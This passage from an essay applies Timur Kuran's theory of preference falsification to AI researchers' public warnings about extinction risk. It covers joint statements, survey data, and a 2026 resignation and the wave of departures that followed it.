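A joint statement can succeed where individual statements fail. In department B, nobody follows the first speaker because nobody is willing to be second. But if an organiser promises to publish the names only once all ten researchers have signed, each will speak alongside nine colleagues, which is enough for even the most cautious. Kuran argues that revealing how many people are hiding their views can itself start a bandwagon if enough are ready to join.

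Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that people wrongly believed, even within the AI community, that there were only a handful of "doomers". In fact, he said, "many people privately would express concerns about these things." The Times reported that he saw the statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. Hendrycks was claiming both pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification, as directly as anyone in the field has. That month, Yann LeCun claimed nearly the opposite, writing that AI researchers mostly respond to prophecies of doom by "face palming".

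Both men were describing what they thought their peers believed, and the 2022 survey of language researchers doesn't fully support either of them. On average, its respondents correctly guessed that over a third of their peers thought an AI catastrophe plausible. That is far more than a handful of "doomers", and this large minority wasn't face-palming. However, the survey didn't ask about extinction, so Hendrycks could still have been right about that.

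At least one industry leader had spoken publicly about the risk before the "coming-out" of 2023. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote this before he ran OpenAI, though critics argue that such warnings now serve his company.

The statement doesn't show when its hundreds of less famous signatories began to worry. But if ChatGPT had persuaded large numbers of researchers to worry, anonymous surveys should have shown a rise in concern. AI Impacts ran one survey in 2022, before ChatGPT, and another in October 2023, five months after the statement, and found no rise. The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed the same, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell. The fall may not be real, because Grace and her colleagues drew the second sample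 from more conferences and journals than the first.

This supports Hendrycks's explanation. If researchers' private concern stayed about the same while far more of them expressed it publicly, they were probably concerned before they signed. But they weren't necessarily hiding it. Few people write an essay about extinction unprompted, and signing a single sentence takes only a minute, so some signatories may have been answering a question nobody had asked them before. The March 2023 open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which a worried researcher could easily oppose.

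The statement also did not set off a bandwagon like the one that toppled the Shah. The AI Impacts survey suggests that far more researchers were worried that autumn than signed the statement. The others may have been waiting for more colleagues to sign first, may never have heard from the organisers, or may have had no settled view.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The next major statement, published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, went further. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and controllable. More than 800 people had signed when the statement appeared, and more than 100,000 had signed by the end of the year.

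The institute also said that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many people "oppose a rush to superintelligence". But signing revealed nothing new about the views of the best-known scientists on the list. Hinton and Bengio had been warning the public for more than two years, and Stuart Russell for about a decade. Russell defended the proposal as a request for safety measures on a technology that, "according to its developers, has a significant chance to cause human extinction".

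Many of the new signatories came from outside AI research, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, political strategist Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Most of the more than 100,000 people who signed weren't AI researchers, so the total can't show how many researchers had been hiding their views. It probably shows that concern had spread to the public, some of whom were following people they admired.

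Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had signed the 2023 statement but didn't sign this one. That needn't mean they had become less worried or less honest. Signing the first meant agreeing that a risk was serious, while signing the second meant asking governments to forbid what their companies were trying to build. An executive could sincerely agree with the first and disagree with the second, perhaps because he thought a ban would fail. Anyone who only counted signatures would mistake the difference between the statements for a change in publicly expressed concern.

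The most reliable way to measure how many researchers had been hiding their views before they spoke openly would be to publish the same one-sentence statement twice, some years apart, and ask each new signatory when they first agreed with it.

### One resignation and 110 million views

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the AI industry, and his resignation drew more attention than either statement. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). By his account, researchers see the danger and continue because they believe a competitor would move faster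 if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and added that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Hubinger publicly gave 10% as his own estimate, but by using "we" he was also describing what his colleagues believe. If he was right about them, he wasn't telling people inside the company anything new. He seems to have been answering outsiders who doubted that researchers meant what they said.

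Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Many people took Hubinger's reply as either a terrible public relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) reports that security experts wanted tighter oversight rather than panic, given the incidents already on record. Within days, the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*).

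This looks very much like a Kuran cascade from outside. A person with little left to lose spoke first, a colleague with more to lose followed within a day, and then powerful people who had seemed committed to racing ahead asked to slow down. Coxon also accused senior researchers of understating their concern in the press to sound sensible.

However, older records are evidence against that reading. In November 2025 Hubinger published an essay on LessWrong called *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document he had written for colleagues at Anthropic. The title alone contained much of what shocked people ten months later. Axios also quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week. He wrote that he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence built without more robust alignment, but he had publicly estimated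 a 22% chance of an AI takeover in April 2023. Axios notes that Hinton, Elon Musk and Amodei had also given estimates of between 10% and 25%, though not all of them were for extinction.

None of these people had been hiding their opinions. Most of the public had just never come across them.

Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gives the best explanation for why Coxon's resignation drew attention when earlier warnings had not. He writes that people had been "striking matches for years" about AI risk, but the public wasn't receptive. He argues that AI breakthroughs and a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face had changed that by September 2026. He describes Coxon as "another AI researcher quitting citing safety risks" who happened to do it at the right moment.

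Lambert's image of the fire is close to the one in Kuran's title, but Kuran was describing people who privately agreed with the first protester. Many of the people who read Coxon's post were learning about the subject for the first time and had no opinion about extinction to hide. Some may have become worried because of what he wrote, and others because the people around them were suddenly worried.

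It remains hard to predict which person's act will set off a wider reaction. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, that dozens of people had set themselves on fire before Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian street vendor whose death began the Arab Spring. Bouazizi's case was the one people filmed and shared. Daniel Kokotajlo had likewise left OpenAI over safety in 2024, and risked most of his family's wealth to be able to talk about it, but the reaction was much smaller than the reaction to Coxon.

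Some people inside the companies may still have begun to state views they had previously hidden. Hubinger could have disagreed with Coxon in private or said nothing, and once he had replied, an Anthropic employee who agreed with him could say so at less risk. But neither man's post, as Stanciuc quotes it, mentions having kept quiet before or having recently changed his mind. Stronger evidence would be many colleagues saying "I couldn't say so until now", but the best-known people who spoke out that month had been saying the same thing for years.

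### The departures of October

According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson was criticizing his employer's behavior, the kind of view that staff have the clearest reason to keep to themselves until they leave. His comment doesn't show whether he had held this view for years or reached it only after seeing how the company handled something that summer. He resigned only weeks after Coxon, so he may also have been following an example, although people rarely give up senior jobs just to follow a trend.

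On 8 October, Bengio went further and urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies, in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He had been concerned for more than three years by then, so only the advice was new. Following it would make speaking openly less risky, because former employees no longer have to worry about a manager's reaction. Each departure might also make the next one easier.

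The following month, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement about the risks that Anthropic was taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that it appeared the day before the company's stock market listing and drew more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. People who work at a company, or hope to, find it harder to criticise that company by name, so if Anthropic employees didn't sign, that wouldn't show that they disagreed with the statement.

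Departures also change how worried a company's remaining staff appear to be. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 researchers are worried about extinction, and half of those 40 follow Bengio's advice and leave. The public would hear 20 new warnings from former insiders and conclude that researchers were becoming more worried. An anonymous survey of the remaining researchers would find 20 worried people out of 80, a fall from 40% to 25%, although nobody had changed their mind.
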